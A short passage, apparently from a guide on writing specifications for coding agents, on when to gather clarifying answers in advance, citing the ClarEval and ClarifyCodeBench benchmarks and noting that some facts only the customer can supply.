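To include questions in her own test, she needs somebody to answer them. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a simulated user with prepared answers. If the agent asks a question that has no prepared answer, the simulated user tells it to follow standard practice.

When a specification will run many times, it is best to ask these questions before the first run. If every customer spends half a minute answering the same question, 55 requests take more time than writing the twelve types. The author should also add the answers to the text. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), models given a vague request and a record of all the right questions and answers did much better than with the vague request alone, but slightly worse than with a complete request from the start.

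Some facts can't be written in advance because only the customer knows them. If his message doesn't make clear which lamp broke, no type, example or test can supply the answer, and the model should ask him.
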